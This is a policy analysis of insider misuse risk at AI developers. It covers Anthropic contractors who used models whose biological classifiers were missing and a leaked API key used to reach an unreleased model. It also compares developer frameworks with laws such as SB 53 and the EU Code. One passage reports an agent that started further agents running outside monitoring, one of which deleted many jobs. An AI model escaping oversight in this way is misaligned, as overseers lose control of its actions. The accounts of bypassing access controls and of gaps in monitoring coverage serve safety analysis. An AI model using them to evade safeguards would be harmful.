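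Random sampling, though good for estimating how common something is, is a poor way to find out whether it happened at all, and one malicious contractor could be enough for a catastrophe. If only one of the 378 transcripts was malicious, staff would have had to read 360 of them to have a 95% chance of including it. They had already read 92 transcripts, and reading the 348 they left unread would have taken less than four times as much work. That seems modest for a company that had just run a model over eleven months of traffic.

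Reading every transcript still wouldn't settle the question, because a malicious red-teamer could pass off harmful requests as assigned work. If readers recognised a malicious red-teaming transcript only half the time, finding none in a sample of 30 would still be compatible with about 18% of all the transcripts, or nearly 70, being malicious. Comparing each transcript with the task that the vendor had assigned would help more than reading the transcript on its own, because it could show that a red-teamer kept returning to one pathogen across unrelated assignments.

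Clubic describes the red-teaming as the work of internal teams. This is probably a misreading, since Anthropic had already set aside the 757 transcripts from its own teams, and it describes red-teaming in a footnote as a job that a vendor might do. Employees are also insiders, but the review of a possible insider problem excluded 63% of the flagged material because they had written it. Staff closely read only the other transcripts. Most of the excluded material was presumably legitimate testing.

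### Could short conversations have done any harm?

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It believes meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes this. He agrees that sustained use is more dangerous than a single conversation, but says that someone trying to make a weapon may be stuck on only one or a few problems, so one good answer could matter a great deal. Anthropic also argues that its models' poor strategic judgement limits what anyone gets from a single interaction. He replies that the person may need a technique or a specific piece of knowledge, not help with strategy. His objection is strongest for skilled people who already have most of a plan.

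Short conversations can also add up to sustained access. The 133 million exchanges come to an average of about 2,660 per contractor, or roughly eight a day over eleven months. The distribution must be very uneven, since some people will have stayed for a week and others for the whole period, but many contractors clearly had the sustained access that Anthropic considers necessary, spread over many conversations. A person can carry notes from one conversation to the next, and a review that flags transcripts one at a time is poorly suited to finding someone who does so.

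Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic says it wants to keep customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. According to ai.rud.is's summary, this is because the steps of a weapons project look harmful only when viewed together over time. If that is a good reason to keep customers' data, it is also a reason to group the contractors' transcripts by person before deciding that none of them was concerning.

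Anthropic is still probably right that no weapon resulted from this. Very few people want to cause mass death, and a chatbot's answers don't provide a laboratory or the manual skill to work in one. Those reasons don't depend on the transcript review, which adds less evidence than its size suggests.

According to The Next Web, the company now also considers it more likely that it has other problems of this kind that it hasn't found. thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had literally gone around them, without a jailbreak. Developers put a lot of work into measuring how hard it is to get *through* a classifier, but those measurements don't help where the classifier isn't running.

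### The corrected rating for February 2026

The gap had been open for about nine months when Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. In that report, the company rated the risk from its models' help with known chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August it wrote that the earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and changed the February rating to low. In the August report, it separately raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, and most press coverage led with that rating.

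The correction changed the rating by only one step, on a scale without numbers. thezvi notes that no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" or "medium", so the outcome depends partly on impressions. He also thinks the revision hints that other ratings may be wrong. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction.

The rating was wrong because Anthropic had left some 50,000 people out of the assessment. No new test had shown Claude to be better at biology than the company thought in February, and it hadn't found an attack. In terms of the product in the previous section, Anthropic had counted the public, who had a low chance of bypassing the safeguards, but not these people, whose chance was much higher.

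### The API key

The smaller breach came to light in April 2026 through a tip from outside Anthropic. The company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to talk to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview.

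The route stayed open for several weeks. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them, and it ran without biological classifiers that block content. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors got no model weights or customer data and did not break into Anthropic's core networks. According to ai.rud.is, the traffic ran through the vendor's environment, not the production service that customers use.

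Anthropic reviewed the logs and rated the risk as low. thezvi agrees that work on biological weapons is unlikely to have been the purpose. He would worry more about distillation, or collecting a model's answers to train another model. That could also lead to misuse eventually, because the copy might have some of the original's dangerous abilities and none of its safeguards.

Unlike the classifier gap, this case involved people deliberately doing something they had no permission to do, which makes it an insider breach in the ordinary sense. There is no evidence that anyone used the models to hurt people. The case also shows that an access list can be wrong without anyone inside the company noticing. These contractors were authorised to use some models and found a way to use a better one, so a count of the people with permission to use Mythos Preview would have missed them. Anthropic responded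 quickly, within 90 minutes of learning about the breach, but it learned about it from someone else.

Both problems occurred on the same platforms and ended in April 2026. The investigation of the key may have led Anthropic to discover that the classifiers were missing, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### The Discord group

In the same month, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised people were using Mythos Preview. Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Mythos AI Leak Raises Alarm Over Offensive AI Security Risks*, a summary dated 22 April, says a small group got in through a third-party contractor's environment by combining insider access with publicly available information. According to a more detailed version on a security company's website, *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, the group belonged to a private Discord channel that tracks unreleased AI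 models, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly worked out where to find the model from the pattern of Anthropic's web addresses for earlier models, and got in with authorised contractors' shared accounts and API keys.

A source told Bloomberg that the group was curious about new models and did not want to cause damage. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments.

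This could be the API key breach seen from the other side. The accounts match on several points and differ on others.

| | Anthropic's account | Press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| When | Tip arrived in April 2026 | Reports appeared by 22 April 2026 |
| Who | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors | A Discord group, one of whom worked for a contractor |
| How | A flaw in a data collection platform yielded an API key | Shared accounts, contractors' API keys and a guessed web address |
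| Where | The vendor environment | A third-party vendor environment |
| Model | Several, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks | Mythos Preview |

The two weeks suggest that Anthropic and the press may have described the same event. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the press reports came about two weeks later, which would fit if the outside tip was Bloomberg's enquiry or came from the same source. But Anthropic wrote of several contractors at more than one vendor, while the press described one contractor and some acquaintances. Borrowing a colleague's key is also different from exploiting a flaw to get one. The public evidence doesn't settle whether this was one event or two, but one seems more likely, because two separate breaches of the same restricted model through vendors in the same month would be quite a coincidence.

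If it was one event, then some of the people using Mythos Preview were not contractors, and nobody had vetted them, not even a vendor with weak screening. They would have gained access with help from someone who worked at a contractor. That person need not have had any harmful purpose, since enthusiasm for new models was apparently enough of a motive.

Fortune (2026) quoted an outside expert named Lindner, who argued that if a random Discord group could get access, then China already had it. That inference is hasty, because the group had a member inside a contractor, which a foreign intelligence service doesn't automatically have. But an intelligence service could try to recruit such a person, and it can offer much more than a Discord channel can. Lindner was guessing about what had already happened, but it was reasonable to warn how little people needed to get access this way.

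### Insiders who stole from AI companies

The clearest criminal case against an insider at an AI developer concerns theft. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about the chips and software Google uses to train and run AI models, while secretly working with technology companies in China. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

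xAI filed a civil suit against a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI.

Neither case involved using a model to cause harm, so neither should count as insider misuse. They do show that an employer's ordinary vetting doesn't reliably exclude people who will betray it, and Ding's method shows that an employee may know how to work around the monitoring. But Ding stood to gain a career and money from what he took, whereas most people would gain nothing from helping to start an epidemic. The rate at which insiders betray their employers for profit would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate at which they would help commit mass murder.

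### Why the absence of a serious case proves little

As of early October 2026, no insider is publicly known to have caused serious harm with an unmitigated model. Models attacked outside systems earlier in the year, but those incidents were not insider misuse because no person had asked for the attacks. For the cyber cases in its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) listed models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, which it sells to the public. This is consistent with misuse by outsiders, although an insider could also misuse an Opus model whose classifiers are off.

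We would expect to see no attacks even if some contractors were malicious. The previous section used invented assumptions that the model adds one percentage point to a person's chance of success and that half of all bad actors escape detection. Under those assumptions, if 1 in 10,000 of the 50,000 contractors intends serious harm, there are five such people, and the chance of no successful attack in eleven months is about 98%. If the rate is 1 in a million, the chance is above 99.9%. Because these chances are so close, seeing no attack barely helps us tell a workforce with five would-be mass murderers from one that most likely has none. A biological attack might also take more than eleven months to prepare, so a model could already have helped with one that hasn't happened yet.

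Attempts should be more common than successes, so we would learn more by searching for attempts. But a developer has to be able to see them, and Anthropic has mostly discovered its problems in other ways. It learned of the API key from an outsider. In another incident, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran outside the monitoring, and the company found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody accused the employee of anything, but someone with worse intentions and the same unlogged access would have been careful not to delete anything.

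As of July 2026, Anthropic monitored its staff's use of its models mainly to catch a model deceiving its user, sabotaging a task, weakening security or hiding what it was doing. An employee who asked a model without safeguards for help with a weapon might not be flagged, because the model would be doing what its user wanted. The system checked a quarter of the potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools, but only about 0.02% of general traffic, and that inconsistently. At that rate, if an employee held 100 ordinary exchanges about a pathogen, there would be a 2% chance that the system would check any of them. Anthropic excluded some non-coding use from monitoring, though it logged most of that use. Researchers working on control of AI systems reviewed around 50 cases a week.

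At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had extended this monitoring to most other forms of agentic use inside the company. That wouldn't necessarily cover plain conversations, and a person needs only a plain conversation to ask about a virus. In the longer term, the company also aims to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including concerning behaviour by human insiders. It calls this goal "eyes on everything", and thezvi judged that the company was not yet close to reaching it in August.

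## Do published assessments and laws count staff and contractors as possible bad actors?

Developers and lawmakers write about insiders mostly as people who might steal a model's weights. They seldom consider an employee or contractor who uses ordinary, authorised access to ask a model for help with a weapon. The clearest exceptions are a passage about customers in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and one sentence in OpenAI's safety framework.

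### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

In its chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic listed eight ways someone might get lasting help from a model protected by blocking classifiers.

| Route | Does it depend on being an insider? |
|---|---|
| 1. Using a publicly known jailbreak | No |
| 2. Finding a private jailbreak | No |
| 3. Getting a private jailbreak from someone else, for instance on the black market | No |
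| 4. Becoming a trusted customer with an exemption, or exploiting another customer's exemption | Yes, if Anthropic approved the person |
| 5. Stealing the weights | Not necessarily |
| 6. Using a copy that somebody else stole and spread | No |
| 7. Redacted | Unknown |
| 8. Asking questions that look harmless | No |

The fourth route includes insider misuse, because the bad actor may be someone Anthropic approved. The company judged this route "overall unlikely, though not implausible", partly because it monitors how trusted customers use its models. But it wrote in an appendix that it does not currently monitor the use of Claude Gov, which potentially has far more exempt users than any other product. The government may well monitor those users, but Anthropic's stated reason was its own monitoring.

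None of the seven visible routes involves an employee or contractor misusing a model at work. The redacted route might involve staff, but it presumably doesn't involve the human feedback platforms, since Anthropic admitted in August that it hadn't considered those platforms in February.

Anthropic's standard for adequate safeguards has the same gap. The company has to argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through "their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A surface is a route to the model. A contractor who rates answers on a vendor's platform isn't using a product or stealing anything, so a developer could meet this standard without protecting against that person. Anthropic's routine checks had a similar gap. It regularly sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service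 to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. Sending them through the feedback platforms as well would probably have exposed the missing classifiers immediately.

Anthropic had also written that it expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. In a footnote, it said that periods when the classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers would be similar to a jailbreak being available, "although worse". It expected these periods to be rare, but the classifiers were down for the contractors for eleven months.

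Some of the report's conclusions hold even though it leaves out insiders. Anthropic argued that its weaker models add little catastrophic risk even if a bad actor has full access to them. It hadn't yet extended its classifiers to novel weapons, but it rated that risk as low because Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to help much. Both arguments apply to insiders as much as to anyone else. The omission matters for known weapons and the stronger models, where Anthropic couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities and relied on safeguards instead.

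Insiders do appear in the report's discussion of security. Anthropic's stronger set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to protect the weights from most thieves. Anthropic excludes three groups from its scope: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders" or insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights. As written, the exclusion covers misuse by these insiders as well as theft. The wording may be broader than Anthropic intended, because the other two groups are mainly hackers.

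In a footnote, Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access. The term therefore has little to do with skill. A junior engineer who can request temporary access to those systems counts as sophisticated, but an expert virologist who only chats with a model does not. Contractors on the feedback platforms would normally count as unsophisticated, which puts them within the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic had aimed to withstand misuse by people like them, but did not assess whether it had done so.

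The report does mention "malicious human insiders" once, as people whom the company's security monitoring tries to catch. It adds that separate systems look for misuse such as bioweapons development but don't cover all internal traffic. Both remarks are in an appendix about preventing sabotage by a model, where Anthropic argues that measures designed for people may also stop a misbehaving AI. Similarly, the chapter on sabotage reports that Claude Gov is more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic noted there that this might matter for misuse but not for sabotage, and did not return to it in the published chapters on weapons.

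### Anthropic's policy

The risk reports are part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic already planned to teach employees about insider risk, encourage them to report it, restrict permissions by role, and hire outside experts to simulate insider attacks. The plan listed all these measures in its security section. Its section on preventing misuse covered vetting for partners who needed relaxed safeguards but included no equivalent for staff.

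On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its commitment by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A blog post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes the older policy's definitions. Those definitions counted "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but the company promised robust controls only against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people with no access to systems that process weights. The distinction again depends on how close a person is to the weights, which doesn't matter if they misuse a model by chatting with it.

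The current policy has stronger language, but mostly in recommendations to the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that Anthropic recommends security against insiders "up to and including the CEO". According to his commentary on the August risk report, the policy recommends that developers whose AI can automate research should show that no user or team becomes significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, and that theft of the weights doesn't add significantly to the risk, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. His summary doesn't make clear whether the condition about insiders applies to misuse or only to theft. He thinks that sufficient security would deal with theft "and maybe internal misuse".

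*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but doesn't commit to following them on its own. It does commit to keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The "eyes on everything" logging plan is one of the measures for automated research, and Anthropic intends to complete it by the time its models reach that threshold. However, a contractor could get help with a weapon from a model that can't automate research.

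### OpenAI's frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, distinguishes models with High capability, which significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, from models with Critical capability, which create a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. In the passage on safeguards before internal use, OpenAI wrote that its approach to Critical models will have to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external", as well as misaligned models.

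This single sentence about what will be needed in future is the clearest acknowledgement in a developer's framework that somebody inside the company might misuse a model. OpenAI did not specify whether "internal" includes contractors and outside testers, and it set no minimum for vetting or monitoring them.

There is no equivalent at the High level. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse when it releases a High model externally, and probably requires safeguards against misalignment when it uses one internally on a large scale. If that reading is right, neither requirement covers an employee who misuses a High model at work, although OpenAI also requires security controls during development.

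The sentence about internal actors became relevant on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September in "Path to Astra". Under its own framework, it therefore has to address malicious insiders who can use Astra. The August post describes work on monitoring, alignment and containment. Monitoring could catch a malicious employee, but alignment and containment mostly protect against the model itself. Axios reported that month, in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face", that the rules would change, so OpenAI may change or remove the sentence.

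OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk of cyber attacks partly as lowering the barriers for "malicious actors". That phrase could include an employee, but it does not prompt an assessor to consider one.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. All twelve include safeguards on the use of their models, which METR defines as measures against "unauthorized use" of dangerous capabilities. Eleven include security for the weights, which METR defines as measures against access by "unauthorized actors". These definitions do not clearly cover a malicious insider, because the developer authorised the insider's access but not the purpose they use it for.

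The policies also set thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous. In METR's extracts, these thresholds describe attackers by their skill and resources. OpenAI refers to "novice" actors with a basic technical background, Google DeepMind to actors with low to medium resources, and Microsoft to people with a relevant PhD. Meta distinguishes small cells with low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups with high skill. An employee could fit any of these descriptions, so the thresholds don't exclude insiders, but they don't specify whether the attacker has to get past the safeguards.

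Microsoft is the most explicit of the four on security. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* requires protection against most cybercrime groups and "insider threats" for high-risk models, and limits access to the weights of its most capable models mainly to research, safety and security teams. Google DeepMind refers to the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. The third of RAND's five levels is the first to cover insider threats. Google DeepMind recommends that level or higher for models that greatly speed up AI research, but only the second level for models that reach its threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

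In their frameworks, Meta and xAI reduce risk partly by limiting access to people they trust. If a model reaches Meta's high or critical threshold, Meta restricts it to a core research team or a few experts and adds protection against hacking and theft. xAI aims to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor and may give trusted parties more of a model's capabilities than the public gets. Restricting access is sensible, but the remaining misuse risk then comes from the people the company trusts, and neither framework includes an assessment of them.

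The table covers the versions of the four companies' frameworks that METR compared in December 2025.

| Document | Insiders as thieves of weights | Insiders as misusers of a model | People identified | Published result that rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 risk reports | Yes, but "sophisticated" ones are out of scope | February: exempted customers. August: contractors too | Customers and contractors | February's rating, corrected in August |
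| Anthropic's policy | Yes | Possibly, in a recommendation to the industry | "Insiders", up to the chief executive | None known |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Not explicitly | Yes, at the Critical level | "Internal" actors | None known |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Indirectly, through RAND's levels | No | None | None known |
| Meta's framework | Theft in general | No | A core team and experts, as trusted users | None known |
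| Microsoft's framework | Yes, for high-risk models | No | "Insider threats" | None known |
| xAI's framework | Theft by non-state actors | No | Trusted parties, as permitted users | None known |

The last column has only one entry, Anthropic's corrected rating. Anthropic made the correction after discovering the contractors' access, not because it had set out to assess insiders.

### Who are the test results about?

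Tests of helpful-only models could fill part of this gap. In the two-day trial on acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic reported that participants using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% (plus or minus 13 points), against 25% for participants with only the internet. The ratio of the two scores was 2.53, just under Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8. Participants using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, for a ratio of 1.70. Every participant using Opus 4 still made critical errors.

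Anthropic discussed what such results would mean for "a threat actor" carrying out a complex project over months. The main uncertainties it listed included the actor's characteristics and skill, how much practical know-how matters, and how well the test tasks stand in for dangerous ones. It did not list whether the actor would have to get past safeguards, which the trial's participants did not have to do.

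Anthropic said that it had removed some dangerous material from its models' training data, and that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this by training the model further. Employees with permission to fine-tune could do the same without stealing anything, but Anthropic made the point only about people with access to the weights.

The 2026 assessments discussed earlier follow this pattern, as none of the developers used its results to estimate the risk from the staff, contractors and evaluators who can already use its model. Anthropic's concern about Mythos 5 was well-resourced teams, the Beam developer drew its conclusion about novices, Amazon's researchers studied non-experts, and the influence-campaign test of Opus 5 covered the model working alone.

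Outside review hasn't addressed this gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers one chapter of Anthropic's February report, about the pace of AI research. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. The review didn't assess who could misuse a model to make weapons.

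METR's review also covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic wrote in February that none of its internal models was more capable than Opus 4.6. But by the time METR wrote an earlier version of its review, based on the report as it stood on 27 April, employees had been using Mythos Preview for two months. An assessment that covers the best public model can therefore miss a more capable one that insiders already use.

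Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request outside reviews of risk reports. The Next Web noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report, the first in which Anthropic assessed the contractors.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The provision on thresholds, quoted by METR, concerns whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The framework must also describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months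 or on another reasonable schedule.

The law requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties", so it explicitly counts insiders as possible thieves. It covers misuse by insiders only by implication. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. One kind of incident that qualifies is the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition does not require the person who gets the help to be a member of the public, so it would include an employee who used an internal model to make such a weapon.

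The definition treats cyber attacks differently, covering those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. An insider who directs a model step by step through an attack is supervising it, so the harm might fall outside the definition. A developer could then leave the case out of its assessment of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also leaves the status of contractors and evaluators unclear. Under the law, giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The law doesn't define internal use either, and a contractor employed by a vendor and working on that vendor's platform isn't obviously internal. A cautious developer would include these people in its assessment of internal use, but a less cautious one could argue that they are neither users of a deployed model nor part of the company.

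SB 53 sets no minimum standard for vetting insiders or monitoring their conversations. The reporting rules might not reveal a lapse either, because most incidents that developers must report involve actual harm. On a plain reading, Anthropic wouldn't have had to report eleven months without classifiers as a critical safety incident, since no one is known to have been harmed. Anthropic noted in its February risk report that it addresses the law's specific thresholds in separate compliance documents, so the report doesn't include everything the company tells the state.

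### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026). New York's legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, so, much like that law, its provisions on internal use imply insider misuse but it sets no specific standard for it. The bill originally passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have served as a general minimum standard, although it wasn't written with insiders in mind. The amended law relies on transparency instead.

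### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and following the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Of the rules considered here, the Code has the most specific section on insiders. Appendix 4.4 requires background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, who might reasonably obtain that access, or who have access to the systems that control it. It also requires training in recognising and reporting insider threats, isolation around models, and checks for tampering with training data. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective.

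This is a minimum standard for protecting the weights. Appendix 4.4 doesn't require a background check for someone who can only chat with a helpful-only model, unless they might also obtain access to the weights. Most of the roughly 50,000 contractors on Anthropic's platforms would not have needed one. Under the Code's section on risk thresholds, as extracted by METR, companies must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk or other measures. A company could use that option to take account of who has access, but doesn't have to.

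The Code also requires companies to give evaluation teams adequate access, including to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if there is one. Companies must consider the security risks of giving that access. The access improves the tests, but complying with the Code can therefore increase the number of people who can use a model without safeguards. Applying the background checks in Appendix 4.4 to these evaluators would be a fairly simple improvement.

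| Rule | Insiders who steal weights | Insiders who misuse a model | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Named | Implied for weapons, doubtful for cyber attacks that a person directs | None for insider misuse |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Much as in California | None for insider misuse |
| EU Code, Appendix 4.4 | Named | Left open | Background checks for people who can reach the weights |

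### What the legal papers conclude

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify three weaknesses in American and European rules. The rules do not make clear which internal systems they cover, assessments at a single point in time miss later changes, and companies know much more than regulators about what happens inside them. The paper's examples are mainly companies that use AI to automate research, run important business processes or handle sensitive data, not employees who want to cause harm.

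All three weaknesses still apply to malicious insiders. SB 53's scope is unclear for outside contractors. The February risk report assessed a single point in time, and staff started using a more capable model that same month. A regulator could have learned little about the missing classifiers from Anthropic's paperwork, because Anthropic itself didn't know about the gap for most of the period. To fix that last problem, a law would have to require developers to check for such gaps as well as disclose what they know.

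Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, asks whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. He sets out four readings of the Act's scope provisions under which it would, then tests them against the exceptions for research and development. He concludes that the provisions can be read together to cover internal deployment, though the research exception complicates the question.

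The Act exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. A company has a stronger claim to this exemption for a helpful-only version kept purely for testing than for an unreleased model it uses to write its software, because writing software puts the model to practical use. The helpful-only version, however, would give a malicious insider the most help.

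## Why do public assessments often leave this group out?

We know the cause of only one omission, which is that Anthropic says it overlooked the contractors' platforms in February. Developers have otherwise said little about why they rarely write about misuse by their own staff and contractors. Some possible reasons have been published, usually to justify something else, such as a redaction. We infer the rest from how companies organise their documents. A reason may justify leaving insiders out of a public report altogether, or it may justify only keeping some details about them private.

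### Assessments follow releases

METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes a habit of testing models just before release, found in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and in METR's own past work. Manufacturers likewise crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, because the main risk is to the buyer. METR accepts that this approach makes sense for AI if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. A defender could add that a release involves one finished model, while internal versions change constantly and nobody could run trials with human participants on all of them.

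A powerful model can harm people before the company releases it. One of METR's examples is employees who misuse a model "for ideological or practical reasons". Testing that starts after staff have begun using the model can come too late to prevent this, so METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

Assessments done only at release would miss Anthropic's Model 2, even though all its users are insiders. Anthropic disclosed the model in its August report, describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and plans to use it only internally. According to The Next Web, it hasn't been through the full set of pre-release tests. The report covered Model 2 because Anthropic publishes risk reports periodically rather than only at releases. Delaney and colleagues expect more such models, since a company may not want to release something that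 would speed up its competitors' research.

One proposal for handling constant changes to internal systems is that a developer should write a report when an internal system poses a higher risk than anything it has released. A helpful-only version can qualify because it has fewer safeguards. Adding a single tool or fixing a bug wouldn't require a new report, but a quarterly report would cover small changes that add up. This seems workable, and it fits the commitment 16 companies had already made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before deployment.

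The habit of tying assessments to product releases therefore explains why insiders are left out, but doesn't justify it. A system card can reasonably cover only the released product if another document covers the versions that insiders use.

### The security team deals with insiders

Public assessments may leave insiders out because developers treat them mainly as a security problem. This is an inference from the documents, which mostly discuss insiders in chapters on security and seldom in chapters on weapons. No developer is known to have given this reason.

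Concentrating on theft is defensible. As METR notes, a company can stop staff from misusing a model by ending their use of it, but the danger of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. The security team also already runs background checks and investigations, so a second team doing the same work would be wasteful.

Controls against theft are poorly suited to catching misuse by insiders. An employee who asks a helpful-only model about a virus takes away a few pages of text, through a route the company approved. Anthropic's policy supports this point, because its recommendation on malicious insiders is separate from those on protecting products and weights. Following it means "accounting for internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces", so it covers misuse as well as theft.

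The recommendation applies to models that can automate research and doesn't appear at the policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. An employee can misuse weaker models too. An insider may be able to do far more damage with a model that can automate research, but that would justify lighter controls on the weaker models rather than none. A company can reasonably put the details of its controls in the security chapter, but the people who assess misuse still have to know that the group exists, because the security team may have no reason to check whether a biological classifier is running.

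### A helpful-only test seems to cover everyone

If a model gives little help with misuse even without refusals, it hardly matters who uses it, as Anthropic argued for its weaker models. A developer that relies on this argument doesn't need a long chapter on insiders, but it should say so. Delaney and colleagues cite a good example from METR's assessment of GPT-5. METR explained that it had skipped some tests for sabotage by the model because the model's ability to carry out long tasks was too limited for those tests to matter.

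The argument no longer works for the strongest models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors working on novel weapons. The models stay below the company's threshold partly because Anthropic changed it from AI that could "significantly help" such people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The change may be justified, since the old wording was vague, but an insider who is already an expert doesn't need a substitute for expertise. Such a person could get significant help from a model below the threshold, and a reader who checked only whether the model had crossed it would miss this.

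A test also covers only its own field. Even thorough biology tests don't measure how much a model would help an employee who wants to break into a power company's network. thezvi finds it odd that the August report excludes cyber attacks from its core threat models, though he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own.

### Insiders are few and vetted

Anthropic gives vetting as a reason for relaxing safeguards. It defends the lack of classifiers on Claude Gov by citing the "substantial initial and ongoing vetting" behind security clearances and the requirement that people use the model on isolated networks and from approved locations. For services that let customers train a model further, the company wrote that it disables the usual protections only for "especially low risk use cases that involve company personnel". It isn't clear whether this means Anthropic's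 own staff or the customer's, but either way Anthropic treated knowing who the users were as part of the reason to trust them.

These are reasons for giving people access. The same thinking may also lead developers to leave those people out of assessments. This is an inference, but a natural one, because people seldom think of trusted colleagues when they imagine attackers.

The claim fails on almost every point for the contractors, since there were tens of thousands of them and many vendors had screened them poorly. It is much more believable for a few dozen researchers whom a company has interviewed and worked with for years. But Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. They also list personal grievances and ideology among an insider's possible motives. Either could develop after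 a person has passed a background check.

A developer that omits insiders because they are few and well vetted is guessing unless it has counted them and examined the vetting. If it has done both, it has already assessed the group and can publish the conclusion in a paragraph.

### Publishing the defences would help a malicious insider

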